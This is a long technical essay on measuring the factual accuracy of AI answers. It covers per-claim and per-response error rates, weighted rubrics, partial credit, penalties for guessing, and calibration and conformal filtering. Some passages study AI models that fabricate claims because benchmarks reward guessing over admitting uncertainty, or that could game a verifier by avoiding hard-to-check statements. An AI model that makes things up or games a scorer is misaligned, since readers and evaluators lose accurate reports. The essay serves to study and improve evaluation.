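Neither average shows how many answers are free of mistakes. If each claim is correct with probability *p* and errors are independent, an answer with *n* claims is entirely correct with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% accuracy per claim, about 36% of answers with 20 claims would be entirely correct (0.95²⁰). Raising that share to 90% would require about 99.5% accuracy per claim.

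Real errors often cluster, because some subjects are harder than others and one mistaken identity can make a dozen claims wrong. The table shows how much this clustering matters. In every row, each answer has 20 claims and 95% of all claims are right.

| How the errors fall | Answers wholly right |
|---|---|
| Exactly one in every answer | 0% |
| Independently | 36% |
| Half the answers have 99% accuracy per claim and half have 91% | 48% |
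| A tenth of the answers have half their claims wrong and the rest are perfect | 90% |
| A twentieth of the answers are wrong throughout and the rest are perfect | 95% |

A precision of 95% is therefore compatible with any whole-answer accuracy from 0% to 95%, so evaluators need to measure both.

### OpenAI's error rates per claim and per response

OpenAI did this for its GPT-5 models, using prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. A grading model with web access listed the claims in each response and looked for errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) counts a claim as wrong if it contains a minor or major error, but counts a response as wrong only if it has at least one major error. The first three columns of figures below come from the card's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last is calculated from them.

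| Model | Claims with any error | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |

o3 does slightly better than GPT-4o per claim and slightly worse per response. The differences are too small to conclude much about the two models, but they are in the direction one would expect if o3 makes more claims per answer and so has more chances to make an error. The size of an improvement also depends on the measure. Compared with o3, gpt-5-thinking has a 65% lower rate of errors per claim and 78% fewer responses with a major error.

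If gpt-5-thinking's errors were independent, about 29% of its responses would contain at least one error, but only 4.8% contain a major error. Either its errors cluster heavily or most of them are minor. These two measures can't show which, because they count different kinds of error.

The absolute figures also depend on the grader, which agreed with human checkers on only 75% of claims. OpenAI found that, where the two disagreed, the grader tended to catch real errors that the humans had missed. If so, human checkers would have reported lower error rates for the same responses.

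OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in December with GPT-5.2, uses the same two definitions. The news site Aigazine reports error rates of 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking. Four months earlier, the model of that name had rates of 4.5% and 4.8%, so the rate per claim had fallen by about three quarters while the rate per response had risen by about half. Neither rate is safe to compare across cards, because OpenAI notes that it compares new models with the latest versions of old ones, and the prompts or the grading may also have changed.

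In 2026 the definitions changed too.

| Card | Error rate per claim | What makes a response wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Yes | A major error |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Yes | A major error |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | No | Any error |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | Yes | Any error |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | No | Any error |

A response with one slightly wrong date could pass in 2025 but would fail in 2026. The prompts also became harder. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both use conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. They also report how often the new model repeats that error. This measure is close to a single-claim test and doesn't depend on how much else the response contains.

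The August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), measures errors in both claims and responses on three sets of difficult prompts. It reports a reduction of roughly 60% in "factual error rates" on all three for the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't specify whether this refers to claims or responses. The two reductions can differ by more than ten points, as the GPT-5 figures show.

### Cells, rows and whole tables in WideSearch

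The gap between the levels is much wider when an answer contains hundreds of facts. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 200 requests for tables of information from the web. One request was for every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from 2010 to May 2025, with the date, name, country, city and venue. The correct table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 cells. The correct tables averaged about 940 cells for the English requests and 2,000 for the Chinese ones.

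People compiled a complete reference table for each question, so the scorer can measure recall against the full answer instead of a target like *K*. Item F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over cells, and row F1 is the same measure over rows. The success rate is the share of tables that match the reference perfectly, so one missing, extra or wrong entry makes the whole table fail.

| | Item F1 | Row F1 | Success rate |
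|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, team of agents | 62.2 | 38.5 | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o3, team of agents | 57.3 | 37.8 | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, commercial product | 59.1 | 36.6 | 4.3% |
| One person working alone | 82.4 | 69.2 | 20.0% |

Claude scored highest of the AI systems on cells and on rows, but o3 produced the largest number of perfect tables. Its lead was about three tables in 200, which is weak evidence that o3 was better at completing a task without errors.

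People produced perfect tables in 4 of 20 attempts. If they had filled in each cell independently with 82.4% accuracy, even a table of 100 cells would be perfect only about four times in a billion. Their errors were evidently concentrated in certain tasks, perhaps because a person who misses one source loses a whole block of rows.

The success rate also depends on things other than factual accuracy. A response gets zero if it isn't a valid table or has the wrong columns. The automatic scorer agreed with human judgements on 98% of items, but even rare errors can make a large table fail. If the scorer had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct cell, a perfect table of 940 cells would pass only 39% of the time.

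Agents have improved since then. *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reports an item (cell) F1 of 80.3 and a row F1 of 56.5 for its system of cooperating agents. The cell score nearly equals the lone human's, but the row score is about 13 points lower, although the human figures rest on only 20 attempts. The system's cell precision was 1 point higher than a simpler agent's in the same tests, and its cell recall was 9.5 points higher. The gain came mostly from finding more of what belonged in the table, so a score based on precision alone would have shown almost no progress.

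### Which number suits which user

Someone who takes a single date or name from an answer needs the error rate per claim, preferably for claims of that kind. An editor who will check everything needs the number of wrong claims per answer, which determines how much there is to fix. By the GPT-5 figures, they would find about one error in each response from o3 and one in every three responses from gpt-5-thinking. The editor also needs a measure of omissions, since checking the claims in a text doesn't reveal what it left out.

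Someone who will act on a whole answer without checking it needs to know what share of responses contain an error. What counts as an error should depend on the stakes. If a patient is following instructions about a medicine, a response with the wrong dose should fail, but one with the wrong year of approval perhaps shouldn't. This is a reason to report major errors separately.

The right level for scoring a table depends on how the table will be used. A job seeker with a list of vacancies can use every correct row even if others are wrong, so row F1 is the natural measure. A financial analyst who wants the total revenue of all the companies in a sector needs every company and every figure, so a table with 95% of its cells right may be no better than one with 80%.

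Developers comparing two versions of a model may prefer the error rate per claim, because a thousand answers contain many thousands of claims, which makes small changes easier to detect. But errors cluster within answers, so there are fewer independent observations than claims. Developers should therefore calculate the margin of error from the variation between answers, because treating every claim as a separate trial will often lead them to mistake random variation for improvement.

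## Weights and partial credit

Reporting major errors separately sorts mistakes into two groups, but a scorer can make finer distinctions by weighting each part of an answer. Suppose someone asks how to take a medicine, and the scorer looks for four things in the answer.

| What the answer should give | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 5 | right | wrong |
| Drug to avoid taking with it | 3 | right | right |
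| Manufacturer | 1 | wrong | right |
| Year of approval | 1 | wrong | right |
| *Score with equal weights* | | *2 of 4 (50%)* | *3 of 4 (75%)* |
| *Score with the weights shown* | | *8 of 10 (80%)* | *5 of 10 (50%)* |

B wins if all four items count equally, and A wins if the dose counts for half.

The scorer must also decide whether the dose item earns some of its 5 points if B gives the right number of tablets but the wrong interval between them. A second decision is whether B should score better for admitting that it doesn't know the dose than it does for getting the dose wrong. Both answers would earn zero in the table, though a wrong dose could harm the patient and "I don't know" would probably send them to a pharmacist.

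### Where the weights come from

*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed the Pyramid method, an early way to score summaries of news articles by weighting the facts they contain. Several people summarise the same articles, and the weight of a fact is the number of people who mention it. In an example about the Lockerbie bombing, all four writers mentioned that two Libyans had been accused, so that fact has a weight of 4. Three dated the indictment to 1991, so the date has a weight of 3.

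To score a new summary, annotators add up the weights of its facts and divide by the highest total possible for that number of facts. Facts that none of the writers mentioned count as zero. Suppose two facts have a weight of 4 and four have a weight of 3. The best summary with four facts would total 4 + 4 + 3 + 3 = 14. A summary with one fact of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one that none of the writers mentioned would total 10, so it would score 10/14, or 71%.

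The weights depend on who wrote the summaries. Nenkova and Passonneau scored four human summaries of articles about a crisis at Philippine Airlines, first using weights from three other writers' summaries and then using weights from nine.

| | Writer A | Writer H | Writer I | Writer J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from three writers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Weights from nine writers | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

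The order reversed completely. They concluded that the method needs at least five summaries to give stable scores for texts of this kind.

In TREC, a long-running series of tests for search and question-answering systems, assessors judge importance directly by labelling each fact that an answer should contain, called a nugget, as "vital" or "okay". *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) uses these labels to define six scores, which differ in how they weight okay nuggets and whether they give half credit for partly supported nuggets. Suppose an answer fully supports one of three vital nuggets, partly supports another and misses the last, and fully supports both okay nuggets.

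| Nuggets counted | Half credit for partial support | No credit for partial support |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 70% | 60% |
| Vital at 1, okay at 0.5 | 63% | 50% |
| Vital only | 50% | 33% |

The 2024 evaluation used the bottom-right rule, the strictest in this example, as its main score.

Many current benchmarks use rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular question. ResearcherBench, which *Autorubric* (2026) uses to test a grading system, has 931 criteria for 65 questions about AI research. Experts gave each criterion a weight from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). The score is

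Σ *wᵢcᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of criterion *i*, and *cᵢ* is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Elsewhere, a method called Core can weight claims by how informative they are, and some forecasting tournaments weight their questions.

### Subtracting points

Under a formula like this, a wrong dose and a missing dose get the same score. HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, separates them by also subtracting points. Physicians wrote criteria that give positive points for good features of a response and negative points for bad ones. A response's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the total positive points available. If the positive criteria are worth 20 points and a response earns 14 of them but also meets a criterion worth −6, it scores (14 − 6)/20, or 40%.

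*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same arithmetic to grade "deep research" agents, AI systems that search many sources and write long reports. It has 2,593 criteria for 101 requests, with weights from −5 to +5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, and a response is "fundamentally flawed" without them.

But the formula only adds up points, so a response that misses a mandatory criterion can still score well. Suppose a rubric has five mandatory criteria worth 5 points each and fifteen optional ones worth 2 each, for a total of 55. A response that misses one mandatory criterion and meets everything else scores 50/55, or 91%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that an overall score of 60% could mean either dangerous gaps or a lack of polish, so they also report failures on mandatory and optional criteria separately.

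Another solution is to give no credit to work that fails one particular requirement. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm behind *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, does this in its version of Harvey LAB, a legal benchmark. Work that contains a material hallucination, meaning a serious made-up claim, gets no credit even if it meets every criterion.

### Weights in a tree

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers, writing all the code themselves. Each paper's rubric is a tree that divides the whole task into the paper's main contributions, and those into ever smaller requirements. A judge marks only the smallest requirements, 8,316 across the 20 papers, as pass or fail. Each item higher in the tree is scored as the weighted average of the scores directly beneath it.

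The tree limits how much the score depends on how finely each result is split. Suppose a paper has two main results, with weights of 2 and 1, and the rubric splits the first into four equal requirements and leaves the second whole. Each of the four requirements is worth 2/3 × 1/4, or 17% of the total, and the second result is worth 33%. Splitting the first result into 40 requirements instead would leave its share at 67%. In a flat list of equal claims, the same change would raise its share from 80% (4 of 5) to 98% (40 of 41).

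Someone still has to choose the weights, and they affect the score as much as the split would have. Starace and colleagues spent several weeks on each rubric, working with one of the paper's authors. The weights reflect each requirement's importance, which may have little to do with its difficulty.

Each of the smallest requirements is pass or fail, but agents can still earn partial credit because there are separate requirements for writing the code, running it and matching the published results. An agent with correct code that never ran gets some of the points. A cheaper version of the test counts only the code requirements. OpenAI's o1 model scored 43.4% on that version, and its scores on the two versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so credit for writing the code is a rather weak guide to whether an agent will reproduce the results.

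### Whether graders agree

A weight of 5 also multiplies the effect of a grading mistake by 5, so it matters how reliably people and models apply the criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether a response met a criterion, and found that the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. HealthBench's developers had found that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, 55% to 75% of the time.

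Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would do little to reduce the disagreement, because differences between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. About 82% was specific to the case. Disagreement was most common for borderline responses, but this is partly true by definition, since a verdict can be near-unanimous only if the physicians agree. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but were no higher when the medical evidence was uncertain. Still, missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation.

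Sharma and colleagues tested whether a middle verdict helps with borderline cases. They gave half credit for criteria that a report "partially satisfied", then counted those criteria as failures instead. The table shows the agents' scores and how well the most reliable of three judge models agreed with human experts. Agreement is measured by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible verdict.

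| Agent | Score, half credit | Score, no half credit | Agreement, three verdicts | Agreement, two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 67.7% | 61.5% | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 66.4% | 59.7% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 56.6% | 48.7% | 0.56 | 0.72 |

Half credit raised every score by 6 to 8 points and left the ranking unchanged. Sharma and colleagues conclude from the fall in agreement that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the systems better. It did not separate these three agents better, but it is less certain that it added ambiguity, because agreement by chance is also lower with three verdicts than with two. If all verdicts were equally common, random guessing would produce agreement of about 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three, a drop nearly as large as the observed one.

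The wording of the criteria also affects agreement on yes-or-no verdicts. Adding short examples raised agreement by 1 to 3 points, but having a language model elaborate on the criteria lowered it by about 20 points.

Researchers haven't settled on whether to give partial credit. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a study of how to train research agents, uses yes-or-no verdicts for the ResearchRubrics benchmark, but for ResearchQA its grader can give each criterion 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

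### Partly right claims

The same choice arises in factuality scoring when a claim has one wrong detail. *TriQua* gives credit for the parts that are right. In its two-sentence example, the first sentence places France in Europe, and the second puts the country's population in 2026 at 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments.

VeriScore keeps the second sentence whole so that the verifier can look for the right population figure, but one wrong detail then makes the whole claim false. RefChecker, an older method, splits the sentence into separate triples, but then has to check "France has a population of 64.5 million" without a date. *TriQua* checks the details together but counts them separately. Its decomposer produces a base triple, (France, has population of, 64.5 million), with two qualifiers, one for the year and one for the exclusion. The verifier checks all three together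 and lists any that the evidence doesn't support. The base triple and each qualifier count as one unit, and the score is the share of units that the evidence supports.

If only the year is wrong, VeriScore gives the two sentences 1 out of 2, because the claim about Europe is right. *TriQua* gives them 3 out of 4.

The choice affects a large part of the score. In a set of ChatGPT biographies, 44% of the extracted facts had at least one qualifier, and qualifiers made up more than a third of all units before repeats were removed. The researchers compared the methods' scores with human scores for 157 of these biographies, running each method with five language models. The table gives averages over the five models.

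| Method | Correlation with human scores | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.90 | 8.2 |
| TriQua, counting repeated units | 0.89 | 8.6 |
| VeriScore | 0.89 | 8.8 |
| RefChecker | 0.89 | 9.0 |
| TriQua, scoring each claim as a whole | 0.89 | 9.6 |

*TriQua* had the smallest error with every model. Scoring a base triple and its qualifiers as one claim added 1.0 to 1.8 points to the error but barely changed the correlation. Partial credit therefore made the scores slightly more accurate as percentages but hardly changed how well they ranked the biographies.

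The comparison also somewhat favours partial credit, because the human scores come from the FACTSCORE study, which gave every short fact the same weight. A method that counts small units should come closer to those scores than one that counts large units, whether or not readers think a half-right claim deserves half credit.

### When a wrong detail should cost the whole claim

A rule that *TriQua* uses for another purpose suggests when half marks make sense. *TriQua* uses a judge model to test whether a decomposer has preserved a text's meaning, and the decomposer is allowed to drop dates and places but not conditions. From "Alice played for Team B in 2008", the decomposer may extract "Alice played for Team B". But if a company offers refunds to customers who cancel within a week, the decomposer may not extract "Customers will receive a full refund", because that would extend the offer to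 all customers.

A scorer could apply the same test to errors by removing the wrong detail and checking whether the rest is still true. If Alice actually played for Team B in 2009, the rest of the claim is true and deserves some credit. If an answer says that customers have a month to cancel when they have a week, removing the condition leaves a false promise, so the claim should get no credit. TriQua's scoring formula doesn't make this distinction and could give both claims 1 of 2.

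Dates don't always pass this test. If an answer says that France had 64.5 million people in 1926, when it had far fewer, the verifier could mark either the year or the number as wrong and give a point for the other. But the sentence is wrong about France in 1926, and without the year, the population figure is true only at certain times.

Passing the test doesn't always justify credit, because the value of what remains depends on the question. If the user asked when Alice played for Team B, the year is the whole answer. In the medicine example, an answer with the right number of tablets but the wrong interval leaves an instruction that is true but incomplete and could still lead to an overdose. A scorer might reasonably give it no credit, or even subtract points.

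### Credit for "I don't know"

If a right answer scores one point and wrong answers and refusals both score zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats refusing whenever *p* is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models keep making things up. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but perhaps less than for a passable answer with made-up facts.

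Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. (For 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

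Penalising errors in this way is equivalent to rewarding refusals. Adding the penalty to every score and rescaling so that a right answer is again worth 1 makes a wrong answer worth 0 and "I don't know" worth *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, declining to answer earns three quarters of the credit for a right answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a version for general readers, also recommends partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

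Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold because the best policy depends on the penalty, which a model would otherwise have to guess. There is some evidence that models can follow a stated threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 27B declined more questions as the threshold rose. Without one, it tended to answer when its confidence was above about 39%, which would be the best policy if a wrong answer lost about 0.6 points.

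A penalty can change which model comes first. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, asked models 6,000 short factual questions and told them to answer only if confident, without the numerical threshold that Kalai and colleagues recommend. The score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

Refusals and partly right answers count as neither right nor wrong. If the correct answer is 24.8, for example, "25" is partly right and scores the same as "I don't know".

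The table shows results from the original test and from Artificial Analysis's October 2026 version, which removed questions that had become too easy. Some figures, including all the percentages of wrong answers, are approximations calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 version* | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 |
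| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 |
| *October 2026 version* | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 |

In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score of the 36 models, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 each answered more questions correctly. In the newer version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads once a point is deducted for each wrong answer. Fable would lead if the penalty were less than about half a point. Fable might therefore be the better choice for someone who can easily check the answers, and Gemini for someone who can't.

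This kind of score can also rank a model highly for answering nothing. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth of 36. The most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions.

A model can decline to answer part of a question by leaving out the claims it is unsure of. If each true claim earns 1 point and each false one loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, the model should include a claim only when its confidence is above *t*. Kalai and colleagues suggest that their framework could instead count a long response as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they think it would be natural to consider degrees. The threshold would then apply to the whole answer. Suppose the threshold is 75% and the model is 95% sure of each claim, with independent errors. Five claims have a 77% chance of all being right, and six have a 74% chance,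 so the model should stop at five. If the scorer judged each claim separately, the model could keep adding such claims indefinitely.

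## Confidence in single claims and in whole answers

A model can assign 95% confidence to every claim in a long answer even when the answer is likely to contain a mistake. A test of whether a model's confidence is justified therefore has to specify whether that confidence applies to each claim or to the whole answer.

### Two kinds of calibration

A model is calibrated for claims if, for example, 90% of the claims it assigns 90% confidence to are true. It is calibrated for whole answers if 90% of the answers it assigns 90% confidence to contain only true claims.

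Suppose a model writes answers of ten claims each, assigns every claim 90% confidence, and gets 90% of the claims right, so that it is perfectly calibrated on single claims. About 35% of its answers will be entirely correct if its errors are independent, but 90% will be if the claims in each answer are always either all right or all wrong. The confidence in each claim is the same in both cases, so readers can't use it alone to judge how far to trust a whole answer. To provide a reliable confidence for the whole answer, the model would also have to estimate which of its errors tend to occur together.

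A model can be calibrated on whole answers without being calibrated on single claims. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) defines an answer's confidence as the average confidence of its claims, and compares it with the share of those claims that are right. Suppose every answer has one claim held at 90% confidence and another at 50%, but the first is right 50% of the time and the second 90%. The average confidence is 70% and 70% of the claims are right, so the answers look perfectly calibrated even though the model is more confident in the claims it gets wrong more often.

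### How splitting changes the measurement

The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share that came true. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by the number of predictions in it:

ECE = Σ *P*(*i*) × |*oᵢ* − *eᵢ*|,

where *P*(*i*) is the share of predictions in bin *i*, *oᵢ* is the share of those that are true, and *eᵢ* is their average confidence.

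Easy claims can make expected calibration error (ECE) almost meaningless. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to all its claims about people's careers, but only 60% of them are true. Its ECE is 30 points. A finer decomposer then adds three trivial, true claims for each of these, such as "Turing was a person", and the model assigns those 90% confidence too. Now 3.6 of every 4 claims are true on average, or 90%, so the ECE falls to zero, although the model is as overconfident about careers as before. Easy claims can also make a well-calibrated model look worse. If 90% of the career claims had been true, the same additions would have raised the ECE from zero to 7.5 points.

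Long answers also have more weight in the ECE, because evaluators usually pool the claims from all answers. Suppose half of a model's answers contain 30 claims each, of which 90% are true, and the other half contain 3 claims each, of which 50% are true. The model assigns 90% confidence to every claim. In the pool, 86% of claims are true, so the ECE is about 4 points. If each answer had equal weight, the ECE would be 20 points.

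Zhang and colleagues found that models mostly looked better calibrated for answers than for claims. For Llama 3 8B's biographies, for example, the ECE was 10.0 points for claims and 5.6 for answers, and the Brier score was 0.178 for claims and 0.033 for answers. Much of the drop in the Brier score comes from averaging. If a model gives each of ten claims 70% confidence and seven are true, the average Brier score for the claims is 0.21. The answer's Brier score is zero, because its average confidence equals its share of true claims. The lower scores for answers are therefore weak evidence that models judge answers better than claims.

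### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence for each claim is to ask the model for one, for example as a rating from 0 to 10. A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so an evaluator can ask it whether a claim is true and read off the probability of the token "True". A third method is to have the model answer the original question several more times and use the share of new answers that support a claim as the confidence in it.

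Even this last method requires choosing whether to count samples that don't mention the claim. If 12 of 20 samples support the claim, 2 contradict it and 6 don't mention it, the confidence is 60% if those 6 count and 86% if they don't. The table shows how much this choice mattered for Llama 3 8B in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues. The AUC is the chance that a true claim has a higher confidence than a false one.

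| Source of the confidence | ECE, biographies | ECE, LongFact | AUC, biographies | AUC, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all samples that support the claim | 10.0 | 8.5 | 83.1% | 77.3% |
| The same, ignoring silent samples | 37.4 | 12.6 | 64.2% | 58.5% |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 26.8 | 3.5 | 71.1% | 66.9% |
| Probability of "True" | 32.6 | 14.3 | 74.5% | 69.8% |

When a false detail appears in only one of 20 samples, the others don't contradict it, which probably explains why ignoring samples that don't mention a claim worked so badly. The ratings had the lowest ECE on LongFact but separated true claims from false ones poorly there. Most LongFact claims seem to have been true, and a model that is nearly always confident will look well calibrated on mostly true claims.

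Samples agreed most at the start and end of an answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these parts contain general statements that recur across samples, such as that a person is famous. Samples therefore often agree on the easy claims that distort calibration.

The seven models in the study are old, and the results for ratings may not carry over to current ones. On biographies, the ECE of ratings fell from 41.5 points for Qwen2 7B to 11.4 for Qwen2 72B, while the ECE of sample agreement hardly changed. Ratings and sample agreement also contain different information, and a weighted combination of the two reduced Llama 3 8B's ECE on biographies to 4.1 points.

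The 2026 study *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compared a wider range of methods on newer models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Five models wrote 500 biographies and answered 400 questions about science and geography, with ten extra samples for each. Scoring each claim by its agreement with the samples gave the best AUC, or came within 0.01 of it, in all ten combinations of model and dataset. A more complex method, which builds a graph linking claims to the samples that support them and scores each claim by its position in the graph, did about equally well. Five samples worked nearly as well as ten.

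The study also scored whole sentences, which contained about five claims each. The table gives the averages for biographies across the five models. In the last method, a model turns the claim or sentence into a question, answers it several times, and bases its confidence on how often the answers are identical.

| Source of the confidence | AUC, claims | ECE, claims | ECE, sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
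| Agreement with samples | 0.77 | 12 | 15 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 16 | 40 |
| Identical answers to a question | 0.60 | 40 | 13 |

Stated confidence is much better calibrated than the question method on claims, but the question method is better calibrated on sentences. About 72% of claims were right but only 44% of sentences, since one wrong claim can make a whole sentence wrong. A method that tends to give high confidence will therefore tend to be better calibrated on claims, and one that tends to give low confidence on sentences, even if neither can recognise an error. The two tests also differed in other ways. For example, opinions were included among the sentences but not among the claims.

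Splitting answers finely also makes the question method work less well. A model might turn the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" into the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" Ryan is also a comedian and a writer, so different answers can all be correct. The original sentence listed all her professions, so the same question written from that sentence has a single correct answer.

A method can rank claims well without producing usable probabilities. One of the graph methods, PageRank, had an AUC of 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies but an ECE of 71 points. PageRank divides a total of 1 among all the claims and samples in the graph, so every score is tiny.

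The study averaged the confidences of an answer's claims to get a confidence for the whole answer. Using the lowest claim confidence instead reduced the correlation with factuality by 0.10 to 0.17. But factuality here meant the share of claims that were right, which favours averaging. The lowest confidence may still be the better guide for someone who needs every claim to be right. Token probabilities for the whole text were unreliable. Their correlation with factuality was 0.56 for biographies by GPT-4o mini and 0.03 for those by each of the two Gemini models.

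### Leaving out doubtful claims

A system can also use these confidences to improve an answer. When the researchers removed the less confident half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. This filtering requires extra samples for every answer. *Only Say What You Know* instead trains models to estimate their own reliability as they write.

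The method applies to models that write out their reasoning before answering. To create the training data, the researchers run VeriScore on each reasoning step. In the simplest version, they label a step "reliable" if its share of supported claims reaches a threshold, and "unreliable" otherwise. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer, keeping what rests on reliable steps and removing or toning down the rest. In a check of 1,000 answers, this raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing new. The researchers train the model on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer so that it learns to produce both without search.

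The table gives average F1@K over five benchmarks. It compares the method with training a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, and with reinforcement learning that uses VeriScore as the reward.

| Model | Before training | Declining to answer | VeriScore as reward | Labelled reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 59.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 |
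| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 68.0 | 71.8 |

The models that learned to decline did badly partly because a refusal scores zero on F1@K. The labelled reasoning beat both alternatives with every model. A second stage of training, in which a stronger model corrected the student's own output, added 1.5 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.9 for Qwen3-4B.

VeriScore supplied the training labels and also measured the results. Since it counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, a model could raise its score by learning to avoid statements that are hard to look up, even true ones. The models rewarded with VeriScore could have done the same, but their scores improved less. Each label also covers a whole step, which can contain several claims. If the threshold were 80%, a step with four true claims and one false one would be labeled reliable, and the false claim could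 reach the answer. The higher F1@K scores show that the answers improved, without establishing that any given label can be trusted.

### A guarantee for the claims that remain

Filtering requires a cut-off, the minimum confidence score a claim needs to stay in the answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose it using conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns scores of any kind into a guarantee about the rate of errors. The user chooses the tolerated error rate, α.

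1. Collect *n* questions of the kind the system will face. Generate an answer to each, split the answers into claims, and have people mark every claim as true or false.
2. Give each claim a confidence score. Mohri and Hashimoto generated five more answers with GPT-4 and counted how many contained the claim.
3. For each answer, record the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or the lowest possible score if it has none. Removing every claim up to that score would leave only true ones.
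4. Sort the *n* recorded scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. For each new answer, split it, score the claims, and remove those at or below the threshold. A language model then merges the rest into a text.

Suppose nine calibration answers have recorded scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For a target of 80%, the threshold is the score in position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.70. A new answer whose claims score 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.30 keeps the first three. For a target of 90%, the threshold is 0.90 and only the first claim remains. For 95%, the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10. There is no tenth score, so the only safe course is to delete every claim.

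The guarantee follows from a symmetry. The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, whose score nobody knows. If the new question is of the same kind as the other nine, that score is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions among all ten scores. The chance that it is no higher than the eighth of the nine recorded scores is therefore 8 in 10, and in that case the filter removes every false claim. In general, if no scores are tied,

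1 − α ≤ *P*(every remaining claim is true) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

The guarantee covers the whole answer that remains after claims are deleted, but the method never multiplies the probabilities of single claims. It holds whether errors within an answer are independent or clustered, because each calibration answer contributes only one number. The scores don't have to be calibrated either. Even random scores would satisfy the guarantee, but the method would then delete many more true claims.

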